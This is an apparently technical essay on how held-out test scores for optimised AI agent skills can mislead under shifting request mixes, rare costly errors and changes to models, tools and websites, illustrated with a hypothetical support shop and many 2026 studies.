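| Refund disputes | 40 | 28 (70%) | 20 (50%) | 2 | 10 |
| All | 200 | 156 (78%) | 164 (82%) | 20 | 12 |

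Let $q$ be the share of disputes in live requests. The new skill solves $90-40q$ per cent of requests and the old one solves $80-10q$ per cent, so the new skill leads by $10-30q$ points. Its lead is 4 points at the test set's mix ($q=0.2$) and disappears when disputes reach a third of requests. When half of requests are disputes, the new skill solves 70 per cent and the old one 75 per cent, so at 50,000 requests a day the new skill would leave 2,500 more unsolved.

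The overall gain of 4 points was too small to distinguish from chance. Testing the two types separately gives clearer results, with an exact paired test giving a p-value of about 0.0004 for the gain on order status and 0.04 for the loss on disputes. Results by type therefore belong next to any overall score, although testing many types makes false alarms more likely. If a new skill were no different from the old one on any of ten types, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 could be as high as 40%.

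Real changes to instructions can improve results on one task and worsen them on another. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested several versions of a prompt on 30 cases each of three tasks: extracting data into a fixed format, answering from supplied documents with citations, and following instructions about format. With the small model Qwen 2.5, adding a list of generic rules raised the number of extraction cases passed from 4 to 22 but cut the number of document-answering cases passed from 26 to 9. The total across all 90 cases went from 50 to 48, so the overall score barely showed either change.

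A fuller rewrite of the system prompt raised the total to 65. Extraction reached 30 out of 30, while document answers fell to 16. A team that looked only at the average would adopt this version, but in a product that handled just these two tasks, it would do worse than the original once document questions exceeded 72% of requests. The generic rules had a different effect on the other model, Llama 3, raising its document score from 19 to 22. Commey ran each case once, on synthetic tasks, and the starting prompt was weak at extraction. The results show that such trade-offs occur, but not how often.

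Optimised text may be especially tied to its original task. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) tested prompts that an optimiser had evolved for one model and task on other models and tasks. The prompts kept most of their gain when the model changed, but they were specialised to their original task.

### Reweighting the score, and what it costs

If the shop knows what share of live requests belongs to each type, it can recalculate a skill's score for the new mix without new test runs. Let $q_k$ be the live share of type $k$ and $\bar r_k$ the skill's average test score on that type. The reweighted score is

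$$\hat V_q=\sum_k q_k\,\bar r_k .$$

This is equivalent to weighting each test request of type $k$ by $q_k/p_k$, where $p_k$ is the type's share of the test set. At an even mix, each order-status request has a weight of 0.625 and each dispute has a weight of 2.5.

Forty disputes now determine half the score, which makes it less precise. The effective sample size measures the loss. It is the number of equally weighted requests that would give about the same precision, if scores vary equally within each type:

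$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{n}{\sum_k q_k^2/p_k}.$$

For the shop, $n_{\text{eff}}=200/(0.5^2/0.8+0.5^2/0.2)=128$. If disputes made up 90% of traffic, it would fall to 49.

The comparison of the two skills loses even more precision, because results changed more often on disputes than on order status. The standard error of the difference rises from 2.8 to 4.2 points. After reweighting, the new skill trails by an estimated 5 points, with a 95% interval from 13.3 points behind to 3.3 ahead. The shop has reason to doubt the new skill, but it can't be sure that the old one is better. A test set with 100 requests of each type would have cut the standard error to 3.1 points with the same number of graded requests.

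Reweighting also assumes that each skill does as well on live requests of a given type as it did on test requests of that type. If the extra disputes concern damaged furniture, while those in the test set concerned late parcels, the 50% may no longer apply. Narrower types reduce this problem but leave fewer test requests in each. Mislabelled requests also cause errors. Hicke and Tomlinson used an AI model to sort conversations by the user's purpose. They based its instructions on earlier work in which such labels agreed only moderately with people's (a kappa of 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

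### Request types with no test results

No weight can make up for a type that the test set lacks. Suppose that 10% of the shop's traffic consists of questions about subscriptions, and that the new skill still solves 82% of the rest. It might solve none of the new questions or all of them. With $u$ as the share of unseen requests, its true average $V$ lies in the range

$$(1-u)H\le V\le(1-u)H+u,$$

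which here runs from 73.8% to 83.8%. The range treats the 82% as exact, so sampling error widens it further.

The comparison between skills becomes even less certain, since one skill might solve every request of an unseen type and the other none. The new skill's 4-point lead on familiar requests, which make up 90% of traffic, contributes 3.6 points to the overall difference. The unseen 10% could add or subtract up to 10 points, so the new skill could be anywhere from 6.4 points behind to 13.6 ahead. It is certain to stay ahead only if unseen types make up less than about 3.8% of traffic.

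Grading a few subscription questions would narrow these ranges, while thousands of extra order-status requests would not. If the shop graded 40 subscription questions, the margin of error for that type would be at most about 15 points either way. Because subscription questions are only a tenth of traffic, the range for the overall score would shrink from 10 points to about 3.

Before new types of request arrive, a team can test its skill on unfamiliar work by keeping whole groups of tasks out of optimisation. *AutoSaddler* (2026), which optimises an agent's harness, does this with two benchmarks, taking its test tasks from simulated users or code repositories that are absent from the optimisation tasks. A random split would put tasks from the same user or repository in both the optimisation and test sets. The score on withheld groups is a good guide to new types of request only if those types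 differ from the old ones about as much as the withheld groups differ from the groups used in optimisation.

An optimiser can learn to handle a new type of request once examples of it exist. *OPTSKILLS* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds a library of skills for mathematical optimisation problems. When no skill fits a new problem, the system tries several methods and writes a new skill if at least one succeeds. After learning from a set of combinatorial problems, the system had 72.79% accuracy on a separate benchmark of unfamiliar problems.

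### Results on later requests

Most of the evidence about later requests comes from systems related to skills, and it suggests that time alone may matter less than a change of users. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, fine-tuned small models on one group of real chatbot prompts and tested them on another. An AI judge compared their answers with those of models fine-tuned on prompts from the same group as the test. Models trained only on prompts from earlier months lost about 44% of comparisons and won 37%. When the training prompts came from a different group of users, defined by how early they had joined and how much they wrote, the models lost about 87% and won 2%.

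This gap did not show up in the wording of the prompts. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, prompts from different user groups averaged 0.61 and prompts from different periods 0.54. A shop that only measured how much the wording of its requests had changed could misjudge the effect on its agent. These losses came from fine-tuning, which alters a model's weights, so their size may not carry over to skills. The prompts came from WildChat, a public collection that over-represents heavy users, according to Hicke and Tomlinson.

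Offline gains can carry over to live use when the range of requests is narrow. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes ten versions of an agent that handles questions about card delivery. Versions that improved more in offline tests also tended to improve more with real customers. The mix of requests can change less within a single use case than across the shop's whole support desk.

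### Users who react to the skill

A new skill can itself change what users send, just as a forecast of light traffic on a road can attract drivers and turn out wrong. This can happen without anyone trying to game the system (*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026). Perdomo and colleagues introduced the study of such effects to machine learning in 2020, and *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys the theory.

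In this theory, the mix of requests depends on what a company has released. Write $P(s)$ for the mix that arrives while skill $s$ is live, $s_0$ for the old skill and $V_s(P)$ for the average result of skill $s$ on mix $P$. Then

$$V_s(P(s))=V_s(P(s_0))+\big[V_s(P(s))-V_s(P(s_0))\big].$$

A test set drawn from the shop's logs can estimate only the first term on the right, because all the logged requests arrived while the old skill was in use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call improving the first term "learning" and improving the bracket "steering".

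A poor skill can look good if it drives away the requests it handles badly. Suppose the new skill handles disputes so badly that many customers phone instead, and disputes fall from 20% to 10% of requests. The skill's average rises from 82% to 86%, although it is no better at handling order questions or disputes. If quick answers about orders instead led customers to bring the agent more disputes, and disputes rose to 40% of requests, the average would fall to 74%.

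Optimising the skill again on fresh logs may not correct this. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model performatively stable if it is the best choice for the data that its own use produces. A different model might still do better once users had adjusted to it. A skill that had driven most disputes away could be stable, since its logs would contain few disputes to learn from. Repeated retraining is guaranteed to reach a stable point if users react weakly enough and the error measure meets certain smoothness and curvature conditions. Edits to a text file do not meet those conditions, so the shop has no such guarantee.

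Users may also keep reacting for some time after a release. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) notes that groups adapt at different speeds, so requests may keep changing while the model stays the same. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) found that chatbot users settle on a way of phrasing requests within a few sessions and mostly keep it. But users began to vary their phrasing again when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The logs aren't proof that the new model caused this, but a noticeable upgrade may disrupt users' habits.

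A trial with some users gives a first idea of how strongly people react. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses the example of a mapping company that tries a new model in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. The share of drivers in the trial who change their route helps the company put an upper limit on its possible error for everyone.

An agent's replies also affect the rest of a conversation. Jiang and colleagues first trained their model on conversations that another model had handled. Some rare failures appeared only once the new model was live, because its own replies led to situations that were not in the training conversations.

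### Splits by date and fresh samples

A random split spreads requests from the same week across the training, selection and test sets. The shop could instead split its logs by date, optimising on requests from January to April, choosing between candidates on those from May and testing on those from June. The score would then reflect about a month of ordinary change. The shop could also repeat this with earlier cut-off dates to see how much the score usually varies from month to month.

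Thomas and colleagues tested whether the dates of evaluation data help predict later scores, using 19 open models on 12 datasets that cover many years. A model's score on the latest year predicted the next year's score with about a third less error than its average score over all earlier years did. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the error in predicting the next month's score more than doubled as the evaluation data aged from one month to twelve. Scores did not always fall over time, as two GPT-5.6 models did worse at predicting citations for later scientific papers but better on later news questions.

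Dates also helped in choosing between models. In yearly data, methods that accounted for time roughly halved the number of choices that lost more than two points of accuracy. In monthly data, the latest score predicted the next one better than the long-run average did, but it was no better for picking the best model. Much of the forecasting error was common to all the models and so did not affect their ranking.

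A split by date still covers only the kinds of change already in the logs. A test on June requests includes no Christmas returns, no questions about a subscription that starts in August, and no reactions to the new skill, which had not yet been released. Logs from the previous December would help with the returns, but not with the subscription or the reactions.

The shop can fill these gaps by sampling fresh production requests once they arrive. Each month, it could label a large random sample by type to estimate the current mix, which takes little effort. It could then grade a minimum number of requests of each type, including new types, and weight the results by each type's share of live requests. Random sampling matters because complaints and flagged conversations over-represent failures. The sample should also include requests for which the agent never loaded the skill.

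Running both skills on the same fresh requests separates the effect of the skill from the effect of the mix. A comparison of scores before and after a release doesn't, because the mix may have changed too. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) tracked an agent's scores around several production releases. Around one change in April, the records could not show whether an earlier release was still taking effect, an unrecorded change had gone live or the people the agent dealt with had changed. The shop can replay single questions with both skills. In longer conversations, the customer's later messages were replies to the skill that was live, so a replay can't show how the customer would have answered the other one.

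## What can a test set say about rare and costly cases?

A random sample of live requests contains few examples of anything rare. Suppose that 0.5% of the support shop's requests, or 250 a day, concern parcels stuck in customs. A random test set of 200 requests has a $0.995^{200}$, or about 37%, chance of containing none of them. The shop would need about 600 test requests for a 95% chance of including at least one, and about 3,100 for a 95% chance of including ten or more.

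### How many clean cases it takes

Even a test with no failures leaves room for a high failure rate. Take a serious mistake, such as sending a refund to the wrong customer, and let $p$ be the share of requests on which it happens. The chance of seeing none in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ cases without the mistake, a team can be 95% confident that the mistake's rate is below $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to the shop's 50,000 requests a day.

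| Cases with no mistake | Highest rate still plausible | Mistakes a day at that rate | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 750 | 82% |
| 300 | 1% | 500 | 74% |
| 1,400 | 0.2% | 107 | 25% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 | almost 0 |

Running the same 300 requests repeatedly is not equivalent to testing 30,000 different ones. The grader also has to be very accurate at this scale. If it wrongly flags one sound result in 1,000, it will raise about 30 false alarms in 30,000 cases. A mistake with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 will occur only about three times in those cases, so someone then has to check every flag by hand.

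Small tests also fail to distinguish a fairly safe skill from a much safer one. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies failure rates by request volume and notes that models with similar benchmark scores may differ tenfold or more in expected failures. If one of the shop's skills made the refund mistake once in 1,000 requests and another once in 10,000, the first would cause 50 wrong refunds a day and the second 5. Both would probably complete a 300-request test without making the mistake.

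### Why an average hides cost

The held-out score counts a wrong refund and a wrong delivery date as one failed request each. To compare two skills by their value to the shop, let $g$ be the gain in the share of requests solved, $v$ the value of solving one, $f$ the rate of a new costly error and $c$ its cost. The change in value per request is

$$\Delta=gv-fc.$$

If a solved request is worth 5 dollars, a gain of 4 points adds 0.20 dollars per request. One new 10,000-dollar error per 1,000 requests costs 10 dollars per request. At 50,000 requests a day, the shop would gain 10,000 dollars a day from better answers and lose 500,000 from the error. The error would lower the held-out score by only a tenth of a point on average.

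The new skill's break-even error rate is 1 in 50,000 requests, or about one error a day. By the rule of three, the shop would need 150,000 test cases without the error to show a lower rate. If a refund limit capped the loss at 100 dollars, the break-even rate would be 1 in 500, and 1,500 such cases would be enough.

Weighting each failure by its cost gives the right average in principle, but a small test can't measure that average accurately. If a 10,000-dollar error occurs on one request in 1,000, its true average cost is 10 dollars per request. In a test of 200 requests, the standard error of that average is about 22 dollars, and most such tests would contain no costly error, giving an estimate of zero. Reducing the standard error to 1 dollar would take about 100,000 requests.

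### How an optimiser can miss the exceptions

Optimisers tend to concentrate on common failures. Yang and colleagues explain that when SkillOpt merges proposed edits, it filters out those specific to one example. *GRASP* (2026) describes another optimiser, which proposes edits for the most frequent kinds of failure, although a single failure with a distinct cause can also prompt one. Both optimisers then test the edit on separate tasks. But if exceptions to a rule make up 1% of requests, a random selection set of 40 tasks has a 67% chance of containing none. In that case, a broad rule that fixes common failures but gets every exception wrong would pass with no penalty.

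Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Synapse*, describe a rule of this kind. Their starting skill for DocVQA, a benchmark of questions about document images, included an instruction to omit units unless the question asked for them. One test question was about a company's total turnover, which the document gave as "41,809.82 crores". The agent answered "41,809.82". A crore is ten million, so the answer was ten million times too small. The agent gave the same answer with the final skills from SkillOpt and two other optimisers, Trace2Skill and SkillBoost.

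Li and colleagues' optimiser, Synapse, rewrote the rule so that the agent kept units printed as part of the value, which corrected the turnover answer. The same edit broke a question about a receipt, where the agent now added a comma after "Pounds". Synapse accepted the edit because the skill passed more validation tasks in total. This was sensible, since a stray comma matters much less than an error of a factor of ten million. But with a grader that marks both answers only as wrong, Synapse could equally have accepted an edit that fixed the receipt answer and broke the turnover answer.

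In this example, the broad rule was already in the starting skill, but optimisers can also write such rules. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, reviewed lessons that agents had drawn only from failed attempts, without access to scores or correct answers. In 24% to 35% of the reviewed SkillOpt updates, depending on the benchmark, a lesson had lost a condition or become more certain than the evidence allowed. In one example, "go back before a new search" became "always go back from a results page". SkillOpt normally also uses scores and successful attempts, so it may make this error less often in normal use.

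Skills can also break tasks by sending an agent to the wrong information. In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) compared agents with and without skills that other models had written from records of earlier failures. Across 18 comparisons, the skills fixed 553 tasks and broke 324. In 59 of the 81 broken tasks from a set of questions about Treasury documents, they found that a skill had led the agent to misread its input. In one case, a general skill for finding figures led the agent to use 949 instead of 549 for public-works spending in 1934, so its answer was wrong even though it subtracted correctly. Some of the 324 breaks may be noise, because Tank and Nama ran each task only once per condition.

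These papers show that broad rules can survive optimisation and that skills can make an agent fail tasks it used to solve. They do not measure how often an optimiser adds a rule that causes serious errors in live use, so that part of the argument remains a hypothesis.

One safeguard is to limit how many working cases an edit may break. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *SkillBoost* that a bolder edit covers more unseen failures than a cautious one but is more likely to break cases that already pass. SkillBoost accepts an edit only if it fixes more cases than it breaks and the share of broken cases stays below a limit. However, the limit treats all broken cases alike and doesn't cover exceptions that are missing from the task set.

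### How to choose hard cases

A team can add rare cases deliberately instead of waiting for a random sample to include them. In *Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude*, guidance for users of Anthropic's Claude models, Martin (2026) recommends cases that a person has judged to be hard, and says a team should be able to explain why a case is hard before including it. Production records, bug reports and support tickets are good places to find specific failures. Two experts should agree on the right result, and the task should state everything the grader checks. A case that fails in every run may be impossible or ambiguous.

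Martin warns against collecting only the cases that the current model fails. Each model has its own strengths and weaknesses, so such a set may measure one model's weak spots rather than what is difficult or valuable in the application. A later model may solve most of those cases and fail on others that the set lacks.

Such a set also gives a new skill an unfair advantage. The shop's old skill failed 44 of the 200 test requests, and the new one solves 20 of those. If the shop tested both skills on these 44 alone, the old skill would score 0%, because the set contains only its failures, and the new one would score 45%. The set would also leave out the 12 requests that the new skill breaks, because the old skill had solved them. Some of the 20 fixes could also be noise. If rerunning the old skill turned 4% of all 200 requests from failed to solved, which is within the range measured for unchanged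 skills, it would solve 8 of the 44, or about 18%.

Live traffic "may skew easy", according to Martin, because users sometimes try only what they expect to work. Phone records and tickets from human staff would help the shop add to its test set the requests that customers no longer bring to the agent.

Once a team adds hard cases to a test set, the overall score no longer estimates the live average. Suppose the shop adds 100 hard requests to its 200 random ones, and the new skill solves 40 of them. The combined score falls from 82% to 68%, although neither the skill nor the customers have changed. The shop can reweight the results if it knows how common each kind of hard request is, but this doesn't work for cases chosen because a skill failed on them. It is simpler to use the random set for the average and report the hard set separately.

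OpenAI has compared how well the two kinds of set predict the behaviour of new ChatGPT models (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The researchers had a new model write the next reply in a representative sample of past conversations and counted several kinds of misbehaviour. They also used a set of prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. For types of prohibited content whose live rate changed by at least half, the representative sample predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time. The set of past failures did so 54% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing.

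The forecasts of actual rates were usually within a factor of two to five. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, 21 times lower than the live rate of 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between the replay and the live system. Overall, the forecasts did no better than assuming each rate would match the previous model's, though they were more useful when rates changed substantially. The study used about 1.3 million conversations, and its threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 0.003%. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that low takes 100,000 conversations without a case.

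### Requests where the skill should not act

Martin's example of a good test set includes a few "should-not-fire" cases. For the shop's refund skill, these could be a question about delivery times that mentions a refund in passing, or a claim that the agent must hand to a person. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) identifies 307 cases in which a skill did harm, 125 through failed tasks and 182 through wasted effort. Some of the tasks failed because the skill did not suit them.

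A skill can affect an answer even if the agent never opens it, because its description is always in the agent's context. Tank and Nama asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the average of a customs-duty rate. With no skills installed, it correctly answered 37.708%. With any of three sets of skills installed, it answered 38.757%, although it opened no skill in those runs. They attributed 14 of the 81 broken Treasury tasks to this effect, but across their experiments the effect helped more often than it harmed. Tests of requests where a skill should not act therefore need a comparison run with the skill removed.

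### Cases that every new version must pass

Some errors are so serious that better results elsewhere should not offset them. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* recommends separate tests for behaviour that already works. The cases come from customer incidents, reported failures and repaired bugs, and nearly all of them should pass. If the shop mixed 50 such cases with its 200 random requests, one failure would lower the overall score by only 0.4 points, and one more correct order-status answer would offset it.

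*When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores a lesson in an agent's memory only if it meets three separate requirements. The lesson must improve results on the tasks it is meant for, keep failures low on counterexamples designed to show that it is too broad, and do little harm on tasks the agent already solves. A large improvement can't make up for missing either of the other two requirements. If a lesson helps but fails in a recognisable group of cases, the system narrows the condition for using it and tests it again. Across tests on websites, apps, tools and long-term memory, 3.6% of the lessons it stored were harmful. The shop could set similar requirements for skill edits and allow no failures on its most expensive cases.

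Requiring zero failures can reject good skills by chance. A skill that handles each of 50 must-pass cases correctly 99% of the time will pass all 50 in a single run only about 60% of the time. Repeated runs help distinguish an occasional slip from a broken rule. To show that the agent fails on a particular request less than 1% of the time, the shop would need about 300 clean runs of that request, which may be worthwhile for the few cases where failure costs the most.

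Must-pass cases cover only failures that someone has already seen or imagined. Anthropic warns that when teams catch problems only in production, they can get stuck in a loop where fixing one failure creates others. The shop should also keep some variants of each incident hidden from the optimiser, which may otherwise write a separate rule for every must-pass case it can read.

### Forecasting failures that the test did not show

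With some assumptions, a team can estimate risks across more requests than its test contains. A request that has caused no failure so far may still cause one occasionally, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the chance $p_i$ that each request $i$ leads to the unwanted behaviour. They then study how the highest of these chances grows with the number of requests.

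Their method converts each chance to a score, $\psi_i=-\ln(-\ln p_i)$, which rises with $p_i$. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score is close to a straight line at the high end. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it. For $n$ live requests, the score $\psi_n$ of the riskiest one, and its chance of failure $p_n$, follow from

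$$\ln\frac{1}{n}\approx a\psi_n+b,\qquad p_n=e^{-e^{-\psi_n}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ describe the fitted line. Suppose that one in 100 of the shop's requests has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a wrong refund, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. A line through these two points gives the riskiest of 50,000 requests about a 10% chance. A test that ran 1,000 requests once each would probably show no wrong refunds at all.

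Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was about a factor of 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

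Most of these experiments calculated $p_i$ from the model's probabilities for particular words. The shop can't do that for an agent that looks up orders and issues refunds over many steps, so it would have to estimate $p_i$ by running each request repeatedly. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers, 100 or 500 per request, and correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the highest risk would exceed 50%. Even 500 runs are too few to measure a 0.1% chance accurately. The forecasts covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, and assumed that live requests come from the same source as the test requests.

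Later methods reduce the number of runs by concentrating on likely failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes one that learns which inputs tend to cause errors, samples more of them and corrects for the oversampling. On variations of school mathematics problems, it measured error rates of 0.01% to 0.1% with a relative standard error of about 1%. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead samples more from partly written answers that seem likely to end in failure. It finds them using the model's internal activity, which a team that uses a model through a commercial service usually can't see.

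The correction for oversampling is essential. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that a search for prompts that cause failures can show where a model fails, but not how likely it is to fail. Their own method estimates the chance of extremely long or repetitive output using only the model's answers, and as few as 200 of them. But it generates its prompts artificially, and the researchers say the results do not estimate how often such output occurs in live use.

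Researchers can also forecast worst cases from estimates for individual requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used such estimates for 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful queries to forecast the highest risk in the other 70%, with good results. The queries were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals, and the random split could put paraphrases of the same query on both sides, so the test did not show how well the method handles new kinds of request.

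A team that compares forecasting methods also needs to decide which errors matter more. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring method for forecasts that can penalise underestimates more than overestimates. For the shop, overestimating wrong refunds might delay a useful skill by a few weeks, while underestimating them could cost 10,000 dollars each time one occurred.

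## How do changes in models, tools and websites break a skill that passed its test?

Environment drift, a change in the models, tools, interfaces, websites or policies that a skill relies on, can stop the skill from working even if customers keep sending the same requests. The skill's text stays the same, but some of its instructions become wrong or unnecessary, or the agent stops loading them. A larger test set does not reduce the effect of this drift on live results.

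### What can change around a skill

The table gives invented examples from the support shop's refund skill.

| What changes | Text in the skill | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | "Check the delivery date before replying", because the old model often forgot | The new model checks anyway, so the rule adds nothing |
| Harness | "Run the refund script to work out the amount" | The new harness does not let agents run scripts |
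| Tool interface | "Enter the amount in dollars" | The refund tool now expects cents, so a customer owed 40 dollars gets 40 cents |
| Page layout | "Choose Pending from the status menu" | The page has tabs instead of a menu |
| Data format | "Dates give the day first" | A new courier's dates give the month first |
| Company policy | "Accept returns for 30 days" | The deadline is now 14 days |
| Other installed skills | Description: "Handles refunds" | A new skill for returns has a similar description, and the agent opens that one |

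*A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) notes that the routines that agents need depend on tools, programming interfaces and company conventions, all of which change faster than developers can retrain a model. This is a good reason to keep such routines in text files, which are easy to edit, but someone still has to find out when a file needs editing.

Rerunning the original test may not reveal that a skill has broken. If the skill and the test's stored answers are both based on a 30-day deadline, the skill will still score 82% after the deadline changes to 14 days. If the test runs on a copy of the order system, a change to the live refund tool won't affect the score either.

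### Why useful instructions expire

Skills often help most when they supply details that a model does not know. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SkillsBench, a benchmark whose tasks come with human-written skills. In one task, the agent must identify flooding days at US Geological Survey stations. The task's three skills explain how to download the water levels, give the exact web address of the flood thresholds and contain code for counting the days. Together they provide a nearly full solution, but it would fail if the thresholds moved to another address.

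Claude Opus 4.6 passed 55.4% of SkillsBench tasks with tailored skills loaded, compared with 35.4% with no skills. When it could only search a collection of 34,000 general skills, it passed 38.4%. Part of the difference between tailored and general skills arose because the agent opened a skill in only 16% of the runs with general skills, but the specific details in the tailored skills probably account for much of the gain.

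Optimised skills mix lasting rules with rules that work only under particular conditions. Yang and colleagues' ALFWorld skill includes a rule to keep a record of the places searched, which would be sensible in almost any house. Their OfficeQA skill includes a rule to treat "oracle parsed pages" as the main evidence. The benchmark has already selected these pages and converted them to text, so an agent that has to find the right page itself would not have them.

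A skill's benefit also depends on what the agent would do without it. According to *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026), which tested software engineering skills, a skill helps when it supplies a concrete procedure the agent would otherwise omit, and does harm when its fixed templates override the task's instructions. A better model can therefore make a skill useless without lowering the test score. If a new model solved 82% of the shop's requests with or without the refund skill, the score would look as good as before, but the skill would only add to the cost of each request.

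A skill that relies on many facts can soon be out of date, even if each fact rarely changes. Suppose the refund skill relies on ten facts, such as units and deadlines, and each has a 2% chance of changing in any month. If the changes are independent, the chance that all ten facts still hold after $t$ months is $0.98^{10t}$, which is about 30% after six months.

An outdated rule can be worse than no rule, because an agent without it might have looked up the current deadline. Let a rule add $g$ points to the score while it is correct and cost $l$ points once it is wrong. If $p$ is the chance that it is still correct, its expected contribution is

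$$pg-(1-p)l,$$

which is positive only if $p>l/(g+l)$. A rule that adds 4 points while correct and costs 12 once wrong must therefore be more than 75% likely to be correct. At a 2% monthly risk of change, it would pass that point after about 14 months if nobody checked it. The held-out score measures $g$ and contains no information about $l$ or $p$.

### Learned skills on altered websites

*SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tested what happens to skills when a website changes but the task does not. Agents learned skills on one version of a site and then attempted tasks on altered versions. The benchmark has 355 tasks on three systems. GitLab, a platform for software projects, changed from version 12.0.0 to 16.0.6, and Magento, which runs online shops, changed from 1.9.3 to 2.4.6. The WordPress site kept its content and software but got a new visual theme. The researchers kept each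 task's goal, records and success criteria the same, and checked by hand that each task could still be solved in every setting.

They made three kinds of change:

- **Contextual shift** is the new version or theme, with different menus, routes and page structure.
- **Perceptual shift** alters fonts, spacing and buttons, along with the hidden labels and tags in the page's code that programs use to find elements. The text and functions stay the same.
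- **Execution shift** covers the page with a pop-up that blocks every click until the agent closes it. Once closed, it does not return during that task.

Chen and colleagues compared four methods of learning skills, running each with DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. AWM writes workflows as text and adds them to the agent's prompt, so it is the closest to a SKILL.md file. ASI writes small Python programs, SkillWeaver writes browser functions after exploring the site, and WALT turns the site's own functions into tools. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over sites and models.

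| Setting | AWM | ASI | SkillWeaver | WALT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original site | 50.1 | 53.7 | 35.1 | 46.8 | 46.4 |
| Original site, perceptual shift | 43.4 | 48.8 | 28.8 | 43.5 | 41.1 |
| Original site, execution shift | 22.5 | 24.4 | 15.6 | 25.5 | 22.0 |
| New version or theme | 41.3 | 41.8 | 17.8 | 41.2 | 35.5 |
| New version, perceptual shift | 37.7 | 33.2 | 13.9 | 32.7 | 29.4 |
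| New version, execution shift | 16.9 | 15.8 | 9.7 | 19.1 | 15.4 |

On the original site, restyled pages lowered scores by 5.3 points on average, and the pop-up lowered them by 24.4. The new version alone lowered them by 10.9 points, and the new version with a pop-up lowered them by 31. Of the three changes, the pop-up lowered scores the most for every model tested. On the new version with a pop-up, GPT-5 mini solved 20.2% of tasks and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 9.9%. All three models date from 2025, so a pop-up may hinder current models much less.

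Chen and colleagues examined how ASI with GPT-5 mini failed Magento tasks that it had solved under the reference conditions. The agent ran out of steps in 6 of the 13 failures with the new version, 9 of the 10 with restyled pages, and 26 of the 29 with the pop-up.

One task asked for the total payment of the last five completed orders. On the old version, the agent opened the order list and gave the right total in five steps. On the new version, it reported an outdated figure in a single action, without finding the new order page. A shop would worry most about this kind of failure, because the run is short and produces no error message.

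In another task, the agent had to find the newest pending order. A status filter that had been a selection menu now appeared in the page's code as a table header. The agent kept trying to select from it and got the same error until it ran out of steps. Software testers have had this problem for years. Research that Chen and colleagues cite found that recorded web tests break mainly because page elements move or change their labels, and less often because a function disappears.

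In the pop-up case, the agent had to find reviews containing the word "decent", a search that normally took three or four steps. Its clicks repeatedly timed out. It noticed that something was wrong and asked whether it could proceed, but it never closed the pop-up, and the run ended after ten steps with no answer.

These traces show how a learned routine can fail on a changed page, but outdated skills can't explain all of the drops in the table. The study did not report how agents without skills coped with the same changes. ASI's agents made only 0.18 skill calls per task on the original site and 0.05 on the new version with a pop-up, while success fell by 38 points. Bad calls could account for at most 5 of those points, and losing the help that skill calls gave on the original site could account for at most another 18. At least 15 points must have some other cause, such as the agent's own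 difficulty with pop-ups. The same calculation isn't possible for AWM, because its workflows are part of the prompt.

A further test on Magento also suggests that outdated details in the skills were not the main problem. ASI solved 14.9% of tasks with a pop-up using skills it had learned afresh on the new version, and 16.7% using its old skills. A redesign can even make tasks easier. In a separate Magento run, AWM solved 32.5% of tasks on the old version, where it had learned its workflows, and 49.1% on the new one.

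### Skills moved to other models, harnesses and benchmarks

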